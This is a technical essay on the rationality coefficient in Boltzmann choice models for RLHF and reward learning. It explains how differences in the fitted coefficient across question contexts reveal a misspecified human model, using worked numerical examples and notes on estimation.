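# Shifts in the fitted rationality coefficient as a sign of a wrong human model

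## The rationality coefficient and three reasons it can change

Reward learning methods infer what a person wants from the choices they make. The output is a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Engineers use these methods when they cannot easily write the goal down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune large language models, annotators compare pairs of model outputs, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high reward.

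People answer such questions inconsistently, so the fit needs a model of how rewards turn into choices. The usual model has one adjustable number, the rationality coefficient β, which sets how reliably a person picks the better option. If the model is right and the person is equally reliable throughout, β should be the same whichever questions are used. If β changes with the questions, that is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it is hard to tell which.

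A hypothetical annotator reads forum posts and picks the better of two machine-written summaries of each. Her numbers are also invented, but the noise in this kind of work is real. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that researchers on one summarization project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Labelers on a later instruction-following project agreed about as often, even though the screening had favoured people whose answers matched the researchers'.

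### The Boltzmann choice model

Write Δ for the reward gap: the reward of summary A minus the reward of summary B. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the annotator picks A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

At β = 0 she picks at random, whatever the gap. At very large β she picks the better summary almost every time. Between those extremes the size of the gap matters a good deal:

| Reward gap Δ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
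|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

Written in log-odds, the formula is log(P/(1−P)) = βΔ, so a plot of her log-odds against the gap Δ is a straight line through the origin with slope β. The probabilities depend only on the product βΔ, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, makes the same point about the scale parameter in the economists' version of the formula.

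The 73% agreement rate can be used to roughly estimate a realistic value of βΔ. Suppose two researchers shared one reward function and one β, judged independently, and the reward gap Δ was the same for every pair. They would agree 73% of the time if each picked the better summary about 84% of the time, which puts βΔ near 1.65. This is only a rough guide because gaps vary between pairs and researchers differ in taste.

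With more than two options, the model gives option c from a set C the probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Offer the annotator three summaries worth 2, 1 and 0, and at β = 1 she picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

Most people who use the formula never estimate β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a heuristic value for all kinds of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes a fixed β as typical of RLHF, and according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations require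 the designer to supply its value.

A wrong guess for β can distort the fitted reward function. Suppose the annotator mistakenly picks the worse of two summaries whose rewards differ by 2. Under the true reward function, that mistake has a 12% chance if β is set to 1, but only about a quarter of one percent if β is set to 3. In the second case, the fitting procedure will change the reward function to make the mistake more probable. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Setting β too low did much less damage in their simulations.

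### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians and psychologists reached the formula separately. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the two-option form in 1952 for paired comparisons. In their model, each item has a positive score and wins with probability equal to its share of the two scores' sum. Setting each score to exp(β × reward) gives the formula for P above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. In the example with three summaries, the annotator picks the summary worth 2 about 2.7 times as often as the summary worth 1, whether or not the third is available. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a chapter of his textbook on discrete choice, credits Luce with deriving the many-option formula from this property and the economist Jacob Marschak with showing that it is consistent with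 utility maximization.

The link to maximization is easiest to see with explicit noise. Suppose the annotator perceives each summary's reward with a random error and picks the summary that looks best. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), her choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Multiplying the rewards by β has the same effect as dividing the errors by β, so the coefficient is an inverse measure of noise.

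Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a more recent justification in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough. In their version, a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many choice distributions meet that condition, and they take the one with maximum entropy because it adds no further assumptions about the person. By a standard theorem, this is the Boltzmann distribution with a β that depends on ε. β goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero, is zero when ε equals the shortfall from picking at random, and is negative when the person does worse than chance.

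The theorem fixes β separately for each set of options, so the argument supports less than it may seem to. Suppose the annotator accepts an expected shortfall of 0.1. With a gap of 1, she may pick the worse summary 10% of the time, which gives a β of about 2.2. With a gap of 2, the same shortfall allows a mistake only 5% of the time, and β is about 1.5. With a gap of 0.2, she can meet her standard by tossing a coin, so β is 0. β would therefore change with the gap even if her standard stayed the same. Maximum entropy gives a reason to expect the Boltzmann shape within one set of options, but it is a further assumption that the coefficient stays the same from one set to the next.

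Jeon and colleagues also conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) disputes that the Boltzmann model captures bounded rationality, because a person choosing with exactly these probabilities would have to know the value of every option perfectly and then add noise. An annotator who skims is limited in a different way, because they never form an accurate view of either summary.

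### Demonstrations, corrections and stops as choices

The formula requires only a set of options and a reward for each, so it applies to much more than paired comparisons. Jeon and colleagues turned this into a method that requires specifying the options the person had and a "grounding", which maps each option to some machine behaviour whose reward one can compute.

For a comparison, the options and what each one maps to are obvious. A demonstration, in which the person shows the machine what to do, is treated as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown. If the annotator wrote a summary herself, for example, the options would be all the summaries she might have written. When someone pushes a moving robot arm, the options are all the possible pushes, and each push maps to the arm's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point. With an off switch, the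 options are pressing it and doing nothing. Pressing it maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing maps to the path the robot was going to take.

Nobody observes the option set behind a demonstration or a push, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the modeller may get it wrong and so infer a worse reward. Published models already use different option sets for the same behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues model an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot, whereas Jeon and colleagues include only "off" and "do nothing". Ghosal and colleagues also score demonstrations one action at a time, reasoning that nobody can select a whole course of events in advance when chance affects the outcome. One model may therefore compare a button press with a single alternative and another with dozens, and the two fitted coefficients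 can differ although the person did nothing differently.

Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, and they allow each signal its own β. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from multiple feedback types, uses separate coefficients to generate its simulated preferences and demonstrations, while *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single β in its general feedback model.

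### Why a correct model implies one β

Suppose the annotator comparing pairs of summaries really has the assumed reward function, chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and has a β of 1 all day. We can sort her choices into contexts, meaning sets of choices that share some condition, such as easy pairs with a gap of 2 and hard pairs with a gap of 0.5.

She gets 88% of the easy pairs right and 62% of the hard ones. Her accuracy drops by 26 points, but β is 1 in both contexts, because the log-odds are 2 for the easy pairs and 0.5 for the hard ones, and dividing each by its gap gives 1. The two contexts are points on the same straight line with slope β, and given enough data, any other grouping of the questions would give the same slope. β is therefore worth tracking instead of raw accuracy, which the model predicts will change with the questions even when β doesn't.

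The contexts have to be based on the questions. If someone sorted the pairs by whether the annotator answered correctly, the fitted β would be infinite for the correct answers and negative infinity for the mistakes, and we would learn nothing about her from either value.

### Sampling error, noise change and structural misspecification

Fitted coefficients can differ between contexts because of sampling error alone. Suppose the annotator's true β is 1 and she judges 100 hard pairs, each with a gap of 0.5. On average she gets 62 right, with a standard deviation of just under 5, so neither 55 nor 69 would be surprising. But 55 correct answers give a fitted β of 0.4, and 69 give 1.6. This error shrinks as the data grow. The word "drift" is better kept for a systematic difference between the coefficients of different contexts, which would remain even with unlimited data and need not involve the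 passage of time.

Drift can come from the annotator. She may tire late in a shift, and her β may fall from 1 to 0.5. She still likes the same summaries by the same amounts, and her log-odds still rise linearly with the gap, but only half as steeply. At a gap of 2, she is right 73% of the time instead of 88%. This is a noise change. Noise may also vary with the kind of task. Ghosal and colleagues expect different amounts of noise in demonstrations and comparisons because a demonstration can be much harder to give. Economists have long had models for such differences. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe one for groups of respondents who share the same preferences and differ only in the variance of their errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, using a scale that depends on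 information about the person giving feedback, with a constant β as a special case.

A noise change refutes the model with one constant β. Anyone who uses that model will put too much trust in the answers the annotator gives when she is tired. But the reward function and the form of the choice rule still hold, so letting β differ between contexts is enough to fix the model.

Under structural misspecification, the assumed reward function, option set or choice rule is wrong in a way that no single value of β can repair. Suppose the engineers' reward function measures only the accuracy of a summary, while the annotator also likes a confident tone and values it at 1. (This is plausible, since Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging language models favour assertiveness over factuality.) Her β is always 1, and the two summaries in each pair have an accuracy gap of 2. When the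 more accurate summary is also the more confident one, her real reward gap is 3 and she picks it 95% of the time. The engineers divide the log-odds of 3 by the accuracy gap of 2 and fit a β of 1.5. When the less accurate summary has the confident tone, her real gap is 1, she picks the more accurate one 73% of the time, and they fit a β of 0.5. Each estimate is the β that best fits its own context under the wrong reward, even though she was equally reliable in both.

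The choice rule can also be wrong. Some modellers assume, for instance, that a person follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. If that is true, the plain formula will fail at large gaps, where it predicts almost no mistakes. Systematic bias is a worse problem. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which most people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If the reward function favours the correct answer, a majority for the wrong one implies a negative β, which is a bizarre description of people who may be entirely consistent in their mistake.

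Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that a language model flags as probably biased, so that those answers count for less. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improves reward learning even when the person's errors are systematic. Both results concern learning a better reward function from flawed data, and both could hold even if the Boltzmann rule is false. A low β may therefore be a useful way to give an answer less weight even if it doesn't accurately measure how noisy the person's choices are.

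The confident-tone example also shows that the coefficients alone are not enough to tell why they differ. An annotator with no taste for confidence, whose β really was 1.5 on one group of pairs and 0.5 on the other, would have produced the same 95% and 73%. The engineers would need a new reward function for the annotator who likes confidence, but only two values of β for this one. Davis and colleagues pass on a warning from other choice modellers that even when a model allows for both explanations, the data may not be enough to separate a difference in scale from a difference in preferences.

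## Why a wrong choice model makes the fitted coefficient move

In the confident-tone example, the engineers fitted β to two groups of pairs and got 1.5 and 0.5, although the annotator's β was 1 throughout. Their arithmetic was correct. A fitting procedure returns a value of β whether or not the choice model is true, and if the model is false, that value generally depends on which questions the annotator answered. To see why, suppose for now that the engineers know the annotator's rewards, so that β is the only unknown.

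### What the fit matches

The usual way to estimate β is maximum likelihood, which means taking the value that makes the annotator's actual answers most probable. For a comparison with reward gap Δ, let y be 1 if she picked summary A and 0 if she picked B, and let P be the model's probability of A. The log-likelihood of her answer is

y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P).

Under the Boltzmann formula, a small increase in β changes log P at the rate Δ(1 − P) and log(1 − P) at the rate −ΔP. Only one of these matters for each answer, depending on what she picked, and the expression Δ(y − P) gives the right rate either way. At the best-fitting β, the rates cancel over all her answers:

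Σ Δ(y − P) = 0.

This is the same as ΣΔy = ΣΔP. Picking A instead of B gains her Δ, so the left side is the reward she collected beyond what she would have had by picking B every time. The right side is the amount the model predicts. Fitting β therefore means adjusting it until the average reward of the model's choices equals the average reward of hers. Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* generalizes this condition to any number of options. Each attribute's average over the chosen options must equal the average the model predicts. Here the only attribute is the reward.

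Unless every gap is zero, the predicted reward always rises with β, so the condition has at most one solution. If the annotator gets every pair right, the condition has no finite solution, because the model approaches a perfect score only as β goes to infinity.

Nothing else about her answers affects the estimate. Suppose she judges 100 pairs with a gap of 1 and 100 pairs with a gap of 2. Three quite different records give the same fitted β of 1:

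| Correct at gap 1 | Correct at gap 2 | Reward collected | β from all 200 | β from gap 1 only | β from gap 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 88 | 249 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 93 | 78 | 249 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 53 | 98 | 249 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The annotator in the middle row does better on close comparisons than on obvious ones, which is very unlikely under the Boltzmann model at any positive β. This pattern shows up in the two separate fits but not in her overall coefficient. When every pair in a context has the same gap, the likelihood condition sets P equal to her share of correct answers, so the fitted β is the log-odds of that share divided by the gap.

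### Where the estimate settles when the model is false

If the choice model is true, the estimate converges to the annotator's own β as the data grow without limit. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that a maximum-likelihood estimate also converges to a well-defined limit when the model is false. He credited Berk and Huber as apparently the first to study this question, and warned that the limit may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted.

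The limit is the value that brings the model closest to the truth, if Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the measure of distance. Suppose that at some gap the annotator picks A with true probability q, and the model gives A the probability P. The divergence is

D = q log(q/P) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − P)).

The divergence D is zero when P equals q and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) briefly explain why it appears. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood per answer approaches q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P). That expression equals −D plus a term that depends only on q, which β does not affect. So the β with the highest likelihood also gives the smallest divergence.

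When the questions have different gaps, the fit minimizes the average of D over all of them, weighted by how often each question was asked. The weighting is harmless if the model is true, because one β brings D to zero for every question. But when the model is false, each gap has its own ideal β, and the fitted β is a compromise that depends on how many questions of each kind the engineers asked.

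Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for reward functions learned from comparisons, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Their example shows how bad the compromise can be. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the language model can only represent rewards in the proportions 1, −1 and 0. One adjustable number multiplies those proportions, just as β multiplies an assumed reward.

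If annotators compare only the first and third responses, the best multiplier is 1, and the best response is ranked last. If they compare only the first and second, the best multiplier is −0.5, and the best response is ranked first. In both cases the annotators follow the Boltzmann rule perfectly with the same rewards, and there is no sampling error, so the coefficient changes sign only because they saw a different pair.

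Ghosal and colleagues used the same projection to study simulated people with systematic biases. Because a simulation gives the exact probability of every choice, they could compute the limiting β directly instead of sampling answers. Some biases gave nearly the same β under different reward functions, and others did not. For comparisons and emergency stops, they summed the divergences of the individual questions. For demonstrations, they averaged over the trajectories the biased person would produce, so situations that person never reaches don't affect β. Two people with different habits can face different sets of choices in the same environment, so the designer does not fully control the mix of questions behind a demonstration.

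In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted coefficient well specified if it stays the same whatever the distribution of the inputs, which here means the mix of questions. Using data on homelessness in Los Angeles, they refitted a regression several times, each time giving more weight to census tracts with a particular share of minority residents. The coefficient on minority share was negative when they emphasized tracts with low shares and positive when they emphasized tracts with high ones.

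The definition holds the person's behaviour fixed and varies only the questions, so it doesn't cover an annotator who gets tired and starts answering the same questions differently.

### An annotator who sometimes answers at random

Suppose the annotator follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 for 90% of the pairs. For the other 10%, chosen without regard to the gap, she isn't paying attention and clicks at random. Her chance of picking the better summary is

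q = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−2Δ)).

The engineers fit the plain Boltzmann model, with no allowance for random answers. With unlimited data at a single gap, they get:

| Reward gap Δ | Correct answers | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 94.8% | 0.97 |

The annotator pays attention equally often at every gap, and her β is 2 whenever she does. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might still conclude that she is much less reliable on easy pairs.

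The fitted β shifts because her accuracy has a ceiling. Half of her random answers are wrong, so she makes mistakes at least 5% of the time however obvious the better summary is, and her log-odds of choosing it can never exceed log 19, or about 2.94. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds keep rising in a straight line with slope β as the gap grows, so the model can only fit this ceiling at a large gap with a smaller β. At a gap of 6, the fitted β would be about 0.49.

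None of the contexts gives the true value of 2. The estimate is closest when the gap is tiny, but even then it only reaches 1.8, because 10% of the answers carry no information about the rewards. If the engineers added the correct random-answer rate to the model, they would get 2 in every row.

If half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3, the fitted β is 1.07, much closer to the large-gap value than to the midpoint of 1.37. Even if only 10% of the pairs have the larger gap, β falls to 1.51, from 1.77 when every gap is 0.5. Careless mistakes on easy pairs lower the estimate sharply because the Boltzmann model makes them so improbable. If the engineers kept β at 2, the divergence would be about 0.11 per answer at a gap of 3 and 0.0013 at a gap of 0.5, roughly 80 times smaller.

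The half-and-half mix also shows how the likelihood condition can hold while the model is wrong at both gaps. At β = 1.07, the model predicts 63% correct at the small gap, where she actually gets 71%, and 96% at the large gap, where she gets 95%. The first error is about six times the second, but each error is multiplied by its gap, and the large gap of 3 is six times the small gap of 0.5. Because the errors are in opposite directions, they cancel, and the model predicts the average reward correctly.

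A coefficient fitted in one context can then cause errors in another. Suppose the engineers calibrate on close pairs, get a coefficient of 1.77, and use it for pairs with a gap of 3. They would expect mistakes on about 0.5% of those pairs, but the annotator makes them on about 5%. Overestimating the annotator's rationality by this much can distort the reward function the engineers fit next.

### Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel noise

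A wrong choice rule does not always lower β at large gaps. The Boltzmann model follows from Gumbel errors, but there is no particular reason for human errors to have that distribution. Suppose instead that the errors are Gaussian, as in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of paired comparisons, and that the difference the annotator perceives between two summaries equals the true gap Δ plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. She then picks the better summary with probability q = Φ(Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

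At a gap of 0.5, she gets 69.1% of the pairs right. The log-odds are 0.81, and dividing by 0.5 gives a fitted β of 1.61. At a gap of 2, she gets 97.7% right, the log-odds are 3.76, and β is 1.88. At a gap of 3, β reaches 2.20. The coefficient now goes up with the gap, although the standard deviation of her errors is always 1.

The difference comes from the tails of the two distributions. When the gap is large, she makes a mistake only if her error is large enough to reverse it. Very large errors are rarer under a Gaussian distribution than under the logistic one that the Boltzmann model implies for differences. With β = 1.61, the Boltzmann model predicts a mistake in about 0.8% of the pairs with a gap of 3, but she makes one in only 0.13%. The engineers have to raise β to fit such a low rate.

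Statisticians often convert between the two distributions by rescaling one to resemble the other. *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) notes that researchers have proposed different conversion factors, depending on how they match the two curves. The values 1.61 and 1.88 differ for the same reason, since a factor that is right for close comparisons is too small for easy ones.

The shift between 1.61 and 1.88 is hard to detect in real data because it changes only a few answers. At a gap of 2, a β of 1.61 implies 3.8 mistakes per 100 pairs, and she makes 2.3. The random answerer is easier to detect because her coefficient falls by almost half between gaps of 0.5 and 3.

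Lapses lower the fitted β at large gaps and Gaussian errors raise it, so the direction of a shift is weak evidence about the choice rule. It is weak because an annotator may well both lapse and make Gaussian errors, and a real change in noise could produce either pattern. Errors in the rewards can also move β, even if the choice rule is correct.

### A feature missing from the reward function

In the confident-tone example, the tone consistently favoured one side within each group of pairs. A missing feature that favours neither side on average can also shift β if it varies more in one context than in another.

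Let d be the gap in accuracy between two summaries, which the engineers measure, and t the contribution of tone to the annotator's reward gap, which they don't. Suppose t averages zero, is unrelated to d and has a standard deviation of s. Her true reward gap is d + t. In terms of noise, she picks summary A when

d + t + e > 0,

where e is a logistic error whose standard deviation is π/(β√3), or about 1.81/β. The engineers see only d. From their side, t and e together are just noise, with a standard deviation of √(s² + π²/3β²). If the sum still looks roughly logistic, they will fit the coefficient that matches this larger spread:

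fitted β ≈ β / √(1 + 3β²s²/π²).

*Logistic regression models for aggregated data* likewise adds the omitted terms to the error and rescales by the new standard deviation, which gives approximately the original distribution.

Suppose the annotator's β is 1. In one context both summaries come from the same program and have the same tone, so s is 0. In another, they come from programs with very different styles, and s is 2. The formula gives a fitted β of 1 in the first context and 0.67 in the second. It is only an approximation. If t is Gaussian, averaging the choice probabilities over t gives these values for pairs with an accuracy gap of 1:

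| Spread of tone s | Picks the more accurate summary | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 69.7% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 64.8% | 0.61 |

The annotator is just as reliable when the summaries come from different programs, but she looks noisier to the engineers because she is responding to something they left out of their choice model.

Medical statisticians know this effect from randomized trials. Randomization makes the treatment unrelated to any feature of the patients, so in a linear model the estimated treatment effect stays unbiased when a feature is missing. In a logistic model, according to *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014), the estimate is biased even with unlimited data. As the formula above shows, a logistic coefficient measures an effect in units of noise, and whatever the model leaves out becomes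 noise. According to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), the bias is zero if the missing variable is the same for everyone or has no effect, and it grows with the variable's variance and with its effect.

The same thing happens in models with more than two options. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) examines a model of how social networks change as people choose which ties to make or drop. In every replication of a simulation, leaving out one variable with an effect of 1 reduced the coefficients on the network's structure by about a fifth. The omitted variable was unrelated to the others, so the shrinkage didn't come from confusing one effect with another.

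If the missing feature is correlated with the measured one, two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose accurate summaries tend to sound slightly more confident, so that each unit of accuracy brings an extra 0.2 of reward from tone on average, while the rest of the reward from tone varies with a standard deviation of 2. The extra 0.2 alone would raise the fitted β above 1, but the remaining variation lowers it, to 0.73 at an accuracy gap of 1. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a study of smoking. An unmeasured taste for risk may lead people both to drink and to smoke, but even with this positive correlation, the fitted coefficient on alcohol can be lower than the true one. So the engineers can't tell from the direction of a shift whether the missing feature is positively or negatively correlated with accuracy.

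### When a wrong model still gives a constant coefficient

A shift in β is much stronger evidence against the model than a stable β is for it. Buja and colleagues make the same point about their own diagnostic. If a coefficient changes when they reweight the data, it is misspecified, but a misspecified coefficient need not change.

The easiest way to miss the error is to compare contexts with the same mix of questions. Suppose the engineers fit β separately to comparisons of summaries from a cooking forum and a travel forum, and on each forum half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3. For the annotator who answers at random 10% of the time, they would get a β of 1.07 on both forums, however many answers they collected, even though the model mispredicts her accuracy at both gaps. Comparing the forums can reveal a change in her attention between them, but not a choice rule that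 is wrong in the same way on both.

An error can also multiply every reward gap by the same factor. If the engineers' rewards are all half as large as the annotator's, the fitted β is twice hers in every context. The predictions stay the same, so the error isn't structural misspecification.

A missing feature can have the same effect while it stays proportional to the measured one. Suppose the tone always adds exactly half as much reward as the accuracy does. An annotator with a β of 1 then gives a fitted β of 1.5 everywhere, and the accuracy-only reward function predicts all her choices correctly. That reward function fails on summaries that are accurate but hesitant. The engineers could not have learned this from the earlier comparisons, however many they had, because tone always rose and fell with accuracy in them.

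A missing feature is harder to detect when it varies independently of accuracy but by the same amount in every context. With a tone spread of 1 throughout, the fitted β is 0.83 at an accuracy gap of 1 and 0.87 at a gap of 3. At the larger gap, the annotator picks the less accurate summary 6.9% of the time, while a β of 0.83 predicts 7.6%. Few projects collect enough answers to measure a difference that small. The engineers would conclude that they had the right reward function and a slightly noisy annotator, and would miss that she cares about tone.

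Finally, two errors can offset each other. Suppose the annotator with Gaussian noise, whose coefficient rises with the gap, also answers at random 4.5% of the time, which makes the coefficient fall as the gap grows. At gaps of 0.5 and 2, the engineers would fit 1.53 and 1.54, so the plain Boltzmann model would appear to pass. At larger gaps her random mistakes dominate, and a third context with a gap of 3 would give a β of 1.24.

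## Estimating coefficients that can be compared

So far the engineers have known the annotator's rewards exactly, but in practice they seldom do. When they don't, the size of β depends on how they measure the reward. A coefficient of 2 on one set of pairs and 1 on another is evidence of drift only if both were estimated using the same reward in the same units, and each from enough answers.

### Fitting β to a known reward

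The engineers can make the reward known by giving it to the annotator. They might tell her to pick the summary that scores higher under a fixed rule, which adds one point for every correct statement and subtracts one for every invented one. Such a rule is a calibration reward. Her own tastes no longer matter, and the engineers can calculate every gap Δ, so β is the only unknown.

Suppose she compares 50 pairs with a gap of 1 and 50 with a gap of 2, and gets 37 and 43 right. She has collected 37 × 1 + 43 × 2 = 123 points more than she would have by always picking the worse summary. The best-fitting β is the one at which the model predicts 123 points. A β of 1 predicts 124.6, which is too many, and 0.9 predicts 121.4, which is too few. Halving the interval a few more times gives 0.95. With more than two options, the engineers maximize the sum of

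β · r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β · r(c))

over all her choices. This is also a search over one number, and the curve has no false peaks.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated world of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, where a reward function gives each colour a number. They drew four calibration rewards at random and asked for each type of feedback five times per reward, for 20 answers per type. The mean error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. They scaled all their reward functions to the same length so that a β from calibration could be used with the rewards they wanted to learn.

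They chose the method for its simplicity and concede that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a given reward function. The annotator might forget the penalty for invented statements, for example, which would leave the engineers with the wrong gaps. Even if she applies the rule faithfully, she may be more or less reliable with a scoring sheet than when she judges by her own taste. Eckstein and colleagues, in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, fitted learning models to the same people in different tasks and found that the parameters carried over between tasks only moderately or hardly at all. A calibrated β is therefore safest for questions that closely resemble the calibration questions.

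In some situations, the reward is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a match, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can then use the player's choices to learn about other parts of the model, in this case the player's beliefs.

### Precision and the choice of questions

The precision of β depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. As the previous section showed, the log-likelihood changes with β at the rate ΣΔ(y − P). When β goes up slightly, each P goes up at the rate ΔP(1 − P), so the total rate goes down by ΣΔ²P(1 − P). Statisticians call this sum the information. With a reasonable number of answers, the standard error of the fitted β is approximately

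1 / √(ΣΔ²P(1 − P)).

For an annotator with a β of 1, this gives:

| Reward gap Δ | Correct answers | Standard error from 100 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.81 | 1,625 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.41 | 426 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.15 | 60 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.19 | 88 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.34 | 282 |

Very close pairs provide little information about β because her answers barely depend on it. At a gap of 0.25, doubling β from 1 to 2 only raises her accuracy from 56% to 62%. Very easy pairs are also uninformative, since she gets nearly all of them right at either value. A pair is most informative when β times the gap Δ is about 2.4, where she is right about 92% of the time. The best gap is therefore about 2.4 if β is 1 and 0.8 if β is 3, so the engineers need a small pilot to get a rough estimate of β before they choose the main questions.

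They shouldn't put every question at the best gap, though, because a single gap would give them only one point on the plot of log-odds against Δ, and they couldn't tell whether the relationship was linear. The formula also assumes that the Boltzmann model is true. If the annotator sometimes answers at random, her lapses distort β most at the large gaps that look informative.

To compare a hard context with an easy one, engineers should use most of their questions on the hard one. Suppose they can ask 200 questions, and the gaps are 0.25 in the hard context and 2 in the easy one. An equal split gives the difference between the two coefficients a standard error of 0.82. Using 168 hard pairs and 32 easy ones reduces it to 0.68, which is the lowest any split can give but still large. Larger gaps in the hard context would help more than any reallocation.

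The formula makes the calibration error of 0.06 reported by Ghosal and colleagues look surprisingly small. Even at the ideal gap, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β, or 0.34 at a β of 1. The reported figure is probably an average over many smaller coefficients or a different measure of error, so 20 comparisons per context can't be relied on to estimate β that accurately. A demonstration, unlike a comparison, contains a choice at every step, so 20 demonstrations can supply hundreds of choices.

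For questions with more than two options, the information about β is the variance of the reward under the model's choice probabilities. At a β of 1, the three summaries worth 2, 1 and 0 give 0.42, almost the same as a direct comparison of the best with the worst. The middle option adds almost no information and gives the annotator more to read.

If the reward is unknown too, the same curvature shows which questions reveal which parts of it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. The program first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one with the most information still to gain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But the main results assume that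 β is known, and a wrong value adds an error that grows with how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

### Why the reward needs a fixed scale

Suppose now that the engineers don't know what the annotator values. They describe each summary by a list of features φ, such as accuracy and tone, and give it the reward θ · φ, where θ is a list of unknown weights. If d is the difference in features between two summaries, her log-odds are

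β(θ · d).

For any positive number c, the pairs (θ, β) and (cθ, β/c) predict the same choices on every question, so no amount of data can separate them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

The usual remedy is to fix the length of θ. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) allows only weights whose squares add up to 1, because β otherwise has no universal meaning. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

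If the engineers fit θ separately in each context, neither rule is enough to make the coefficients comparable. Suppose βθ is 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for tone in one context, and 1 and 0 in another. If the squares of the weights in θ add up to 1, β is 1 in both contexts. If the weights themselves add up to 1, β is 1.4 in the first and 1 in the second. Whether β has moved depends on an arbitrary convention, because the annotator seems to want different things in the two contexts. If βθ had been 0.3 and 0.4 in the second context, β would have fallen by half under either convention, because the coefficients are comparable when the same θ fits every context.

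The length itself matters much less, because a wrong length multiplies every β by the same factor and leaves the ratios between contexts unchanged. Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true length and still recovered the relative weights accurately.

Reward units can differ by accident. One program may add up the reward over a 25-step path while another takes the average per step, which changes β by a factor of 25. Standardizing rewards within each context is a subtler mistake. Suppose all the hard pairs have a reward gap of 0.5 and all the easy ones a gap of 2. Dividing each set by its own typical gap turns both gaps into 1. An annotator with a β of 1 throughout then gets a fitted β of 0.5 on the hard pairs and 2 on the easy ones, a difference caused entirely by the standardization.

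### What has to connect the contexts

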